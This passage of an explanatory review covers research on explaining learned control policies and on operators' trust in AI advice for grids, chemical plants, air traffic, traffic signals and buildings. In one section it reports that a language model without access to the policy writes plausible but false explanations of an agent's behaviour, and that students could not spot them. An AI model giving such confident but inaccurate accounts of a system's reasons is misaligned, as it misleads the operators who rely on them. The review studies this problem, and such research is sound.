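| New method | 23 | 1.65 | 46–59% |

The new method roughly doubled the understanding score, but the groups were not entirely comparable. Each began with 30 people, and the researchers excluded those who never looked at the counterfactuals, which only two of the groups had. The 23 people left in the new method's group may therefore have been more attentive than the others.

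Participants also chose which agent should play for them, once to score points and once to survive. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices. The researchers argue that a good choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn many more points by eating ghosts while they are blue, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Similarly, an engineer at a water company could learn from an explanation that one policy avoids expensive electricity and still not know whether it suits a town with an old, leaking main.

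People did not feel better informed either. The new method did not improve satisfaction, and the group without counterfactuals was significantly more satisfied than the group with the older method (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5). Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered screens.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues compare their result with a separate experiment on reward decomposition by Septon and colleagues, whose participants earned about 60% of the maximum score on a similar task. That is slightly more than participants earned with counterfactuals, but engineers have to design the agent and its reward for decomposition from the start, so the method cannot explain a network that a vendor has already trained.

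Narayanan and colleagues measured only understanding. They analysed answers from 51 people who predicted where a simulated character would go in a maze. The character's policies were randomly generated rules, not learned ones. Some questions came with a tree that covered the whole policy, and others with a contrastive tree that referred participants to a simple policy they had memorised: go up in the lower half of the maze, down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

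Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of tree. People answered faster with the complete tree if it was smaller than the contrastive one, or if both were large, with nine or ten leaves. Even when the contrastive tree was smaller, it had no clear advantage, perhaps because the effort of recalling the known policy offset the benefit of a smaller tree. An operator who has used the same pump rules for twenty years would recall them with much less effort than someone who learned a policy a few minutes earlier, so contrastive trees may be more useful in a control room than in this experiment.

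### Feeling informed

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in an experiment with 286 participants. The experiment studied advice, not reinforcement learning. Participants read short stories and answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual assistant, which was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made each one support the assistant's suggestion, even when the suggestion was wrong.

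The researchers randomly assigned people to receive one of seven kinds of explanation or none, and no two groups differed significantly in how much they trusted the assistant. Average trust scores ranged from 60.5 to 66.2 across the seven kinds, compared with 63.1 with no explanation. The group that received decision trees averaged 61.0. People who rated the explanations as clearer and more useful did trust the assistant more, with a correlation of 0.56, which the researchers take to confirm that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. But the random assignment is a stronger test, and the correlation could mean that some people give everything higher ratings.

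The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted either right or wrong suggestions. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, better predictions did not come with significantly more trust either.

In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, a master's thesis at Washington State University, Pierson had 232 people answer questions about two learned agents that played *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants predicted the agents' moves, identified risks to them and assessed their abilities. They received a video summary of important moments, an explanation based on data about the agent's play, or both. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers than the videos. Here too, the trust people reported did not directly correspond to how well they did. Pierson concludes that researchers should measure trust and effectiveness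 separately.

If these results carry over to infrastructure, a vendor who wants to show that a display works would have to ask operators what the pump will do next, and include some nights when the controller is about to make a mistake. Asking operators whether they find the display clear and trust the controller more would not be enough.

### Fluent text, right or wrong

Language models make explanations easier to read, but this also makes their errors harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues tested model-written explanations with 29 university students, who predicted the next move of a simulated rescuer. The researchers had written the rescuers' strategies themselves, so they could check the explanations against the real reasons. With text based on a decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation. The decision-tree text worked about as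 well as explanations written by a human expert.

Without the tree, the same language model often wrote explanations that were plausible but false. The researchers looked at moments that could fit either of two strategies: clearing rubble as soon as the rescuer found it, or exploring every room first. When the rescuer was exploring, the model identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the tree. It got none right without the tree, even when it received examples of the rescuer's past moves instead. It tended to answer as if a rescuer would clear rubble immediately, which a sensible person might do. Similarly, if a pump started because electricity was cheap, a model without access to the policy might attribute this to a low tank, the usual reason.

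Students were no better than chance at spotting false statements in the explanations. They liked the text based on past moves about as much as the text based on the tree, although the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the tree. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit what the rescuer was doing but still preferred it because it could have been right for another strategy.

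A controlled experiment on language models' answers raises the same concern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect, much like explanation A in the invented example. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This suggests that a display should give operators something to check, such as the water level and price behind a decision, rather than a more polished explanation.

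*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists the effect of explanation quality on calibrated trust as an open question. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's explanation need not match the process that produced its answer, and studies people who cannot solve the problems themselves. Operators are often in this position because they have no independent way to work out the best pump schedule.

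Excessive trust may fall more consistently when a system corrects people than when it explains itself. *CRiDiT* (2026) reports this result from a pilot study of 15 chatbot sessions. The pilot was small, and its measure of trust depended heavily on the starting point. It compared people's questionnaire scores with the model's 92.5% on a standard test, so all 15 participants counted as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it.

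### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes explaining black-box models, which are too complicated for people to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. The explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong, and its readers cannot tell when. She recommends models that people can read directly, and disputes the common belief that these perform worse.

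Suppose a distilled tree has 95% fidelity, meaning that it chooses the same action as the pump's network 95% of the time. The tree would then disagree with the pump on about five of the pump's 96 daily decisions. The operator could at least notice those cases by comparing the two.

It is harder to notice when the tree matches the network for the wrong reason. If electricity becomes cheap at 11 p.m. every night, the network may start the pump because the price has fallen, while the tree's rule is to start it at 11 p.m. Their actions match every night, so the tree's fidelity is perfect. If the company then switches to a tariff with cheap electricity at midday, the network starts pumping at midday, but an operator who learned from the tree expects the pump to wait until night.

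Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not describe how the agent decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be useful". They compare their explanations with those people give for the behaviour of other people and pets, which may be inaccurate but still help people plan. On this view, an operator needs to know whether the tank will be full before the morning peak, not how the network calculated each action.

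The reply to Rudin's objection is strongest where an explanation is incomplete but true, because the objection is about false explanations. For example, an operator can rely on an invariant for the water level even though it leaves out nearly everything about the controller.

The counterfactual experiment supports both sides. About half of the new method's altered screens failed to produce the intended action, so they were false explanations of the agent, but people who saw them still understood the agents better. An altered screen can draw attention to the right object, such as a ghost, even if it is wrong about that particular move. But people understood the agents better with the method that had more faithful counterfactuals. The rescue experiment also supports both sides. People made better predictions with text from an approximate tree, as the reply would suggest, but they could not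 spot the false statements, which is Rudin's concern.

Summaries of important moments avoid part of the problem because they show actions the policy took, but they can still mislead by leaving something out. The program chooses the moments using the network's own estimates, so if the network wrongly rates a situation as harmless, the summary may skip it. A pump policy that never encountered a burst main in training might give similar estimates for pumping and waiting when one happens, and the operator would then never see that night in the summary. The Pong participants did not lower their ratings when an important kind of moment was missing. Engineers could add burst mains, pump failures and new tariffs to the summary, whatever importance the network gives them.

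## Operators' tests in infrastructure

Unlike most participants in the experiments so far, an operator who follows bad advice can cause a citywide blackout. Several research teams have tested AI systems in or near control rooms, sometimes with the professionals who would use them, but few of those systems were learned policies.

| System | What produces the actions or advice | Who took part | Comparison |
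|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, power grid | Optimisation | 8 grid operators | None |
| ACAT, power grid | A neural network, trained without reinforcement learning | 1 engineer with control-room experience | Written procedures |
| Adviser for a chemical plant | A model built by experts, plus a learned policy | 47 students | On-screen procedures without advice |
| Hawk and Falcon, air traffic | Rules (Hawk) and optimisation (Falcon) | Air traffic control instructors | Each other |
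| MARLens, traffic signals | A learned policy, with a display that explains it | 6 researchers and 10 students | None |

None of these tests compares a learned policy with a rule-based controller.

### Choosing a plan for the Dutch grid

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. One of its operators' main worries is congestion, when a line or transformer has to carry more power than it safely can. If the overloaded equipment switches off automatically, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Operators can often prevent this by changing connections in a substation to reroute the power.

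GridOptions forecasts congestion up to 24 hours ahead and suggests such changes, but does not carry them out itself. Its optimisation method looks for several good but different plans instead of a single best one. An operator first sees which hours and parts of the grid will be overloaded under the default plan. The operator then adds alternative plans to the table, compares their remaining overloads, and can open a drawing of a substation to see exactly what to switch.

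Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator did 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed any of them. Four completed every task alone, two asked a question only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The EU-funded research project AI4REALNET supported the work.

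All eight operators also filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance. Their average score was 69.2 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate trust. The questionnaire covered familiarity with AI tools, general confidence in them, and willingness to use this one every day. The operators had little familiarity with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they were positive about its potential to support their work. The score therefore reflects their attitude to AI advice more than their trust in a particular plan.

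Usability scored much higher, at 91.7, but only three operators rated it. The researchers chose two of them because they did best on the tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. The third had done less well. Because different people answered different questions, the gap between 69.2 and 91.7 is not evidence that the operators found the tool easy to use but doubted its advice.

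GridOptions never gave the operators a poor plan during the test, so the result can't show whether they would notice one. The experiments on explanation that included only a good policy have the same limitation. Viebahn and colleagues suggest including poor plans in future tests. They also point out that the three operators reported almost no workload, and that a more stressful situation might change the results.

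Nobody used GridOptions without its tables and drawings, so the evaluation doesn't show what these explanations changed. One hint from the recordings is that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the plan involved, which means they recognised at least some of the advised actions.

Operators can currently choose among the tool's plans but can't ask it for a different kind of plan. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes letting them do so. In two sessions at TenneT, operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, the weather forecast may still be consistent with several patterns of congestion, so operators want to explore options without committing to one.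 After an unexpected outage, they need one workable plan within minutes.

In the proposed design, an operator facing an outage would tell the tool which region to focus on and set a five-minute time limit. An operator planning for tomorrow could ask whether a plan made for one weather forecast would also work under another. A similar kind of control reduced algorithm aversion in the 2018 forecasting study. Koster and colleagues do not present a trial of their design, so it is not yet known whether operators would trust the tool more if they could steer it.

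### A neural network and an operations manual

Grid operators also prepare for equipment failures. In contingency analysis, software calculates what would happen if any single line, transformer or generator were lost. If the loss would overload other equipment or push a voltage out of range, operators adjust the grid in advance.

ACAT, a prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, recommends these adjustments. Its neural network learned from many simulated grid conditions and the problems each would cause, not from rewards for its own actions. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues tested ACAT in the laboratory's replica control room (*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, 2022).

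One person took part. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, a shorter paper by the same group (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems, experience of real-time control rooms and earlier jobs at several utilities. He worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid, with and without ACAT's advice, and could always consult a printed operations manual.

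Parts of the manual read like a rule-based controller. If a failure would push a voltage below 92% of its normal value, the operator has 15 minutes to correct it but may not cut off customers. Below 90%, the operator may cut customers off if the voltage could otherwise collapse. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a neural network with rules, although a person had to interpret the rules and carry them out.

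After each trial, the engineer rated either ACAT or the procedures from 1 to 5 on five components of trust, including reliability, understandability and faith in how the system would handle untested situations. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated ACAT lower than the procedures on every component. ACAT's average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

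His reasons mostly concerned what ACAT recommended and how it presented its advice, so they would presumably have applied equally to a rule-based program that did the same. ACAT often recommended cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. It also identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself, and in many scenarios he ignored it.

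Wenskovitch and colleagues argue that ACAT sometimes helped the operator even though he didn't trust it. They scored each solution by how much it changed the grid, so lower scores were better. In one scenario, his final solution scored 182 with ACAT and 369 without it. But he had already solved that scenario once, and his score also fell, to 285, when he repeated it without ACAT. Another scenario gives better evidence because he saw it with ACAT first, scoring 491, and then scored 568 without it the next day. However, his score was worse with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, so low trust in such a tool seems reasonably well calibrated.

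In the first scenario, the engineer rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but by the second, those ratings had dropped sharply. He evidently gave the tool a fair chance and lost confidence after seeing a few recommendations, although he said he hadn't used it long enough to judge its reliability.

Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also improve the recommendations. Even a perfect explanation of why ACAT recommended cutting off customers would not have persuaded an engineer who could see how to keep them connected.

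### An agent that warns before it fails

An operator could make good use of an imperfect controller if it warned them before its mistakes. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, built this idea into a competition for software agents that run a simulated grid. Reinforcement-learning agents had done well in earlier competitions in the series. In 2021, agents could also send the operator an alarm when they had little confidence in their actions.

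The competition gave the imaginary operator a limited attention budget, because an agent that raised an alarm every few minutes would be useless. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but only one every 16 hours on average.

An alarm also had to come at a useful time. Anything less than 10 minutes before a blackout was too late for an operator to study the problem, and anything more than an hour before was too vague. If an alarm came *m* minutes before the blackout and fell within those limits, its score was

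score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × r

where r was 1 if the agent named the right one of three regions and 0.67 if it named a wrong one. An alarm 35 minutes ahead in the right region earned the full 100 points, as many as avoiding the blackout altogether. At 20 minutes it earned 40 points, or about 27 for the wrong region. An agent that let the grid black out without a useful alarm lost 200 points. Alarms made up 30% of the total score and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

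A water company could apply the same idea to a learned pump policy. On a hot afternoon, the policy might display a warning that the tank is predicted to run dry by evening. The operator could then calibrate their trust in the policy by watching that tank closely after a warning and attending to other tanks the rest of the time.

The competition does not show whether alarms have this effect, because it represented the operator with a number. In that model, a false alarm uses up as much attention as a correct one. Marot and colleagues expect irrelevant warnings to damage the relationship between operator and agent, and after a false alarm a real operator would probably respond more slowly to the next one. The method also requires the agent to detect when it cannot handle a situation, even one missing from its training.

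### Learned advice in a chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe an experiment in which people received advice from a deep reinforcement-learning system while running a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The researchers report 47 participants, but their two groups, of 23 and 25, add up to 48. All were students, whom the paper describes as non-experts with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms.

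Both groups had procedures on their screens for every alarm. One group also had a box with suggestions from two sources. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, diagnosed the fault and selected the relevant step of the procedure. If that step required an exact setting, such as the flow of nitrogen into a tank, a learned policy supplied the number. The box showed this number if it was within a range calculated by the probabilistic model, and otherwise showed the range. The range restricted the learned policy much as fixed limits can restrict a pump's network, except that here a person made every adjustment.

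Each participant faced three emergencies of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand to keep the pressure up. If air gets into such a tank, the mixture can catch fire. In the third, there was a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired a fault elsewhere.

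The group with advice reacted faster, recovered from alarms faster and reported a lower workload. The plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. The paper contradicts itself on overall performance and awareness of the situation. The group without advice performed better overall according to the results section, but the discussion says the group with advice did. The paper also reports that people with advice were less aware of the situation, then concludes that the advice increased awareness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that advice from a learned policy makes people better operators.

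The paper contains even less evidence about how that advice affected trust. Only the group with advice answered questions about trust in the system, and only once, after all three emergencies. Without ratings from before the advice or from people who received another kind of advice, the researchers could not measure whether anything raised or lowered trust.

Higher trust in the system correlated with faster reactions, a slower pulse and less sweating. Abbas and colleagues suggest that participants with more trust were more relaxed. Trust may have relaxed them, but it's just as possible that calm, quick participants found the advice easier to use and therefore trusted it. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. The researchers examined more than 30 measures and highlighted correlations above 0.4. In a group of 25, two unrelated measures have roughly a 5% chance of a correlation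 that strong, and 30 measures form 435 pairs.

People who considered the learned policy's exact number important tended to trust the whole system more. Participants also rated whether the number had increased their trust, but those ratings reflected what they believed about the cause. To test whether the number increased trust, the researchers could have shown half of the group the exact number and the other half only the range, then compared their trust ratings.

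Eye-tracking showed that, given the same advice, some participants read only the suggestion box, some compared it with the written procedure, and some ignored it and followed the procedure. Participants who considered it important to check the advice opened more of the plant's displays. For this experiment, the researchers assumed that the learned policy's numbers were ideal, so someone who copied every number without thinking would have seemed an excellent operator.

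*Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a similar simulated plant, but it was larger and better designed to show which kind of support makes a difference. It divided 92 people with training in chemical engineering into four groups of 23. The groups differed in whether they had a rationalised alarm system (one that engineers have pruned and ranked by urgency), on-screen procedures and AI support. The researchers could therefore estimate how AI support affects performance, workload and decision-making when people already have good alarms and clear procedures. Adding a group advised by a rule-based system, and a few wrong suggestions in each group, would make the experiment a test of trust in rules and learned policies.

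### How instructors grade an air traffic controller

The test most like a professional examination is in air traffic control, where people still make all the decisions. New trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control company, take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course for software in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* and asked NATS instructors to grade two agents, neither of which was a learned policy.

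Hawk is rule-based and follows a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts and discussions with instructors about its performance. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising height sooner. Falcon uses optimisation to search for a safe and efficient route for each aircraft, representing its plan as a series of points and heights and repeatedly adjusting them.

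Each agent handled three half-hour exercises that the instructors had held back for testing. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report on four competencies, including "controlling" (the technique of directing aircraft) and "coordination" (handing aircraft to the neighbouring sector at the agreed place and height). An assessor then used all three reports to pass or fail the agent on each competency.

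| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk after revision, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In January, Hawk failed everything, but instructors gave it higher marks than Falcon for controlling. Carvell and colleagues explain that experts had helped to supply Hawk's techniques, so the instructors recognised them. Falcon tended to look for highly optimised paths rather than use the orderly, repeatable methods that NATS teaches. This fits the Hanabi results, in which experienced players judged most harshly the partner whose moves followed no convention they knew.

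Falcon passed coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed requirement of the optimisation, so Falcon considered only plans that met that requirement. Each agent did best on the part of the job that people had specified explicitly, through rules for Hawk and a constraint for Falcon.

In the basic course, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon never broke this limit, and according to the assessor's comments, Hawk also kept aircraft separated throughout. Both agents still failed on safety because NATS teaches a stricter standard, under which aircraft must at every moment be on course to stay separated even if they receive no further instructions.

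Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 34,000 feet, and another has to climb from 30,000 to 36,000 feet across its path. An agent might calculate that the climbing aircraft will be safely above the other before their paths cross, and clear it to 36,000 feet. But if the pilot starts the climb late or the aircraft climbs slowly, the two could meet at the same height, and someone would have to intervene. A trainee learns to clear the aircraft only to 33,000 feet until the two have passed each other, so that they stay 1,000 feet apart even if the radio fails.

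Applying the taught standard, the assessor found six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. Both agents would have passed on safety if the assessor had counted only near misses.

The standard is an invariant, like the limits on the tank's water level, so it should hold regardless of wind or the pilot's reaction time. An instructor can check it for each instruction without predicting the rest of the exercise or reading the agent's rules. In principle, a shield like the one for the simulated water tank could make a learned policy meet the same standard.

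Between January and August, the developers revised Hawk using the instructors' reports. The assessor had written that Hawk made short-term plans but did not always take the wider situation into account, so the developers changed its logic to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, the assessor noted that Hawk was now doing this and gave it a pass for planning. Changing a rule in response to an instructor's remark is probably easier than turning the remark into a new reward and retraining a network. But the published grades include no second round for Falcon, so they can't show whether rules are easier to improve than an optimiser.

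To check whether the grades were consistent, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by human trainees and others by agents. The instructors' grades had an average rank correlation of 0.59, far above chance but well short of complete agreement. They agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees, so the method appears to suit both.

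These grades measure competence, and an instructor might pass Hawk on every test but still not want to work with it. Other researchers have studied acceptance more directly. In one experiment included in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected each solution that automation proposed for conflicts in simulated airspace.

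Hawk's techniques might make its proposals easier to accept, but a technique that instructors recognise may not be the one a particular air traffic controller would choose. For the same conflict, one experienced person might turn an aircraft and another might keep it at a lower height. Both solutions could be safe and conventional, yet each person might prefer advice that matches their own solution. Hawk's grades don't show how much this match matters, because instructors judged its work against a common standard, not their own solutions.

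### Finding faults in learned traffic signals

For traffic signals, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MARLens*, studied a set of learned policies. Each of four simulated junctions, arranged in a square, had its own neural network. At each step, a network kept the green light where it was or switched it between north–south and west–east traffic. The reward was

reward = −(queue length + 2 × s)

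where s was 1 if the light switched and 0 if it didn't. A switch therefore cost as much as two extra units of queue, which discouraged the networks from changing the lights too often.

MARLens is a display for examining such networks. It replays the traffic, shows which roads most influenced each decision and how strongly the junctions affected one another, and uses decision trees to approximate the networks' choices. Ten traffic-engineering students tried it and rated statements about its workflow, visual design and usability on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for every statement was above 5.7. The students did not rate their trust in the signals, and they had no rule-based controller or simpler display for comparison.

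Six researchers with experience of traffic signals, reinforcement learning or both also explored MARLens. One of them noticed a training run in which vehicles lost very little speed, normally a sign of smooth traffic, although the reward was mediocre. The display showed that two junctions had kept the light green for west–east traffic throughout. Vehicles in that direction hardly slowed down, which kept the average speed loss low, while the north–south queues grew until they blocked the junctions.

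He then examined the finished policy and found a few vehicles stranded at one junction after the main flow of traffic had changed direction. The junction's network had based its decision on an empty approach road and ignored the road where the vehicles were waiting. He suggested adding waiting time to the reward or setting a maximum duration for each green light. The second suggestion would constrain the learned policy with a written rule.

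Here an explanation gave an expert good reason to trust a policy less and helped him see what to repair. But he was not a typical user, because he and the other five experts had advised Zhang and colleagues on what the display should do, and each had about an hour to explore it. Exploring a display at that length would suit an engineer deciding whether to install a policy or retrain it. An operator on duty in a traffic control centre would get more use from a short message that a car has been waiting at a red light for five minutes.

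## Why organisations keep rule-based control

A water company could trust a learned pump policy completely and still keep its two rules. To install the policy, it also needs money, data, skilled staff and legal cover, and a lack of any one of these could be enough to stop the project. For the tank, the obstacles might look like this:

| Obstacle | Why the rules would stay even if everyone trusted the policy |
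|---|---|
| Installation cost | Connecting and tuning the policy costs more than the electricity it would save |
| Data and sensors | The policy needs demand readings, but the site has only a level gauge |
| Maintenance skills | The local electrician can change 2 m to 2.2 m but can't retrain a network |
| Unclear savings | Nobody can tell whether the policy or a wet summer lowered the bill |
| Liability | After a dry night, the company could defend a standard rule more easily than a network's decision |
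| Certification | The inspector has a test for written control logic but none for a network |
| Procurement | The tender asks for a controller with fixed start and stop levels |

In all seven cases, an outsider would see only that the company had kept its rules, which is also what they would see if its operators had distrusted the policy.

### Buildings: measured savings, few buyers

Researchers have tested advanced controllers on real equipment most often in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) draw on their review of 56 field tests published between 2005 and 2023. The tests covered reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which plans ahead. The researchers expect both methods to cut costs and emissions by 15–25% compared with conventional rule-based control,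 yet neither has spread widely. To their knowledge, Siemens stopped working on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls stopped around 2019.

Henze and colleagues think the main reason is that nobody has clearly shown businesses that the technology pays. Field studies measure the savings but seldom report the cost of installation, and the few available figures are discouraging. Predictive control of two floors of one office building took ten person-months of engineering. QCoefficient, a company that optimises cooling in skyscrapers, typically pays about $60,000 for access to a building's automation system, according to its chief executive. He estimates that providing this access costs the system's supplier only about $10,000.

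Suppose a building spends $100,000 a year on HVAC energy and a new controller would cut that by 20%. Even an owner who fully trusted the controller would need three years of savings to recover the access fee, and longer to recover the engineering costs as well.

The savings also depend on what the new controller replaces. Several speakers at the 2023 workshop behind the paper said that the quality of the old control matters more than that of the new. Engineers can sometimes save a lot by repairing stuck dampers and clogged filters, and an advanced controller may then get credit for those savings.

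Better rules can also provide much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Guideline 36, from the American engineering society ASHRAE, sets out standard control sequences for HVAC. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* compares these rules with reinforcement learning in a test building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| Reduction in HVAC energy against conventional control | Guideline 36 rules | Reinforcement learning |
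|---|---|---|
| Field tests | 45% | 66% |
| Simulated year | 42% | 54% |

Over the simulated year, the learned controller used 21% less energy than the Guideline 36 rules, but the rules achieved nearly four-fifths of its savings. An owner who could use those rules would have to decide whether the additional 12 percentage points of savings justified the cost of installing and maintaining a learned policy.

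The case for learned control in homes is newer and less certain. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Reinforcement learning used 22% less energy than the existing controller, and predictive control used 20% less. However, occupants were slightly less comfortable with reinforcement learning, and predictive control performed better once the researchers took comfort into account. The learned controller was also unusual because it planned with a simplified physical model of the house it had fitted to data, so it was more like predictive control than a large neural network.

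Reinforcement learning took less engineering work than predictive control but was harder to run reliably. The researchers had to modify their first choice of algorithm because it proved unworkable in the house. Before their study, the published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes that they knew of totalled 43 days. A landlord would have no evidence of how such a controller would behave in its fifth winter.

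Savings from control, unlike savings from insulation, can also disappear if a network connection fails or an annoyed operator switches the controller off. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. Many buildings lack even the basic equipment. Meyer, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, reports that only 13% of small commercial buildings have sensor and control systems, largely because of cost.

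Rule-based control may not always be cheaper. Buildings are adding solar panels, batteries and car chargers, and electricity tariffs are becoming more complicated. Henze and colleagues argue that writing good rules for so many devices will become increasingly hard and expensive. The owner of such a building might choose a learned policy because it costs less than rules, without trusting it any more than before.

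### Traffic signals: compliance and liability

Learned signal controllers have made less progress outside simulation. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, wrote that, to their knowledge, no city had ever deployed one. *GuideLight* (2024) made the same claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (March 2026) still listed problems to solve before such controllers would be ready for real roads. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (June 2026) trained and tested its controller in a simulation of a single junction. Academic papers could easily miss a company's local trial, but they give no sign that any city routinely uses learned signal control.

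Cities accept some complex controllers as well as simple ones. Adaptive systems such as SCATS and SURTRAC already adjust real signals to the traffic, and SURTRAC does so by searching through possible schedules. A driver could not work out the next green light from that search, but SURTRAC's designers made the safety requirements fixed inputs that the search has to satisfy.

Compliance is a separate obstacle to using learned policies. Chen and colleagues explain that American traffic signals must follow a federal manual, and that states add their own requirements and recommendations, such as a minimum green time. Some settings, including the length of the yellow light, are left to "engineering judgement". An engineer can build the fixed requirements into a learned policy by removing every forbidden action. But a network cannot exercise professional judgement, so a person still has to choose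 and defend the settings left to judgement.

A city's procurement specification can exclude a learned traffic-signal policy that meets every safety rule. According to *GuideLight*, the industry expects signals to give each direction its turn in a fixed order, which drivers find intuitive, but almost all the learned controllers it reviews can choose any direction at each step. A city would have to change its specification to buy such controllers, even if it fully trusted them.

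Sensors are another problem. Chen and colleagues cite a review of learned signal control in which 67% of the papers did not specify where the traffic data would come from. Real detectors under the road wear out, and cameras are less accurate at night and in bad weather. The benefits of learned control are also unclear, because researchers often compare their controllers with fixed timetables rather than with the adaptive systems that cities could buy.

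Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020) argue in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* that government agencies are legally responsible for drivers' safety, so they will probably not adopt a controller that people cannot interpret and regulate. For example, after a crash at a junction, an agency that used a fixed timing plan could produce the plan and the standard behind it, while an agency that used a neural network could produce a record of what the signals did but would struggle to explain why. An engineer might believe that the network causes fewer crashes on average and still prefer the plan, because a court would be examining one particular crash.

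Ault and colleagues' controller scores each possible set of green lights and chooses the one with the highest score. They call the policy "regulatable" if an increase in any one input, such as the number of waiting cars, always moves a score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. They do not require a short list of rules. In one example, westbound traffic keeps its green light while eastbound cars wait to turn left, because the westbound score is 22.53 and the eastbound score is 19.31. Nearly half of the westbound score comes from the speed of cars approaching in the westbound left-turn lane.

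An engineer who thinks the eastbound lane is too short for its queue can give that queue more weight. An increase of about 61% would be enough to turn the eastbound light green. The full version for a four-way junction has 256 adjustable numbers, so it would be hard to read in full, but an engineer can see which way each change will shift the decision. This could help an agency explain how its signals behave, although the argument that agencies would otherwise refuse them comes from the researchers themselves.

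### Fixed limits and a way back to rules

An organisation does not have to choose between a learned policy and its old rules. Engineers often let the policy make suggestions while simpler software keeps the final say. For the tank, the arrangement could work like this:

1. Every 15 minutes, the policy proposes to run or stop the pump.
2. A fixed check, like the shield for the simulated tank, rejects any unsafe proposal.
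3. A separate program, called a watchdog, looks for missing readings, impossible values and lost connections. If it finds any, it hands control back to the two rules.
4. The operator can switch to the rules, or run the pump by hand, at any time.

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case of AI control with a rule-based fallback. Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind first built a system that recommended settings for operators to check and apply. In 2018, DeepMind described its successor in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose settings that would save energy within safety constraints, and the data centre's own control system checked them again before applying them. Operators could turn off AI control at any time and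 return the cooling to its conventional rules.

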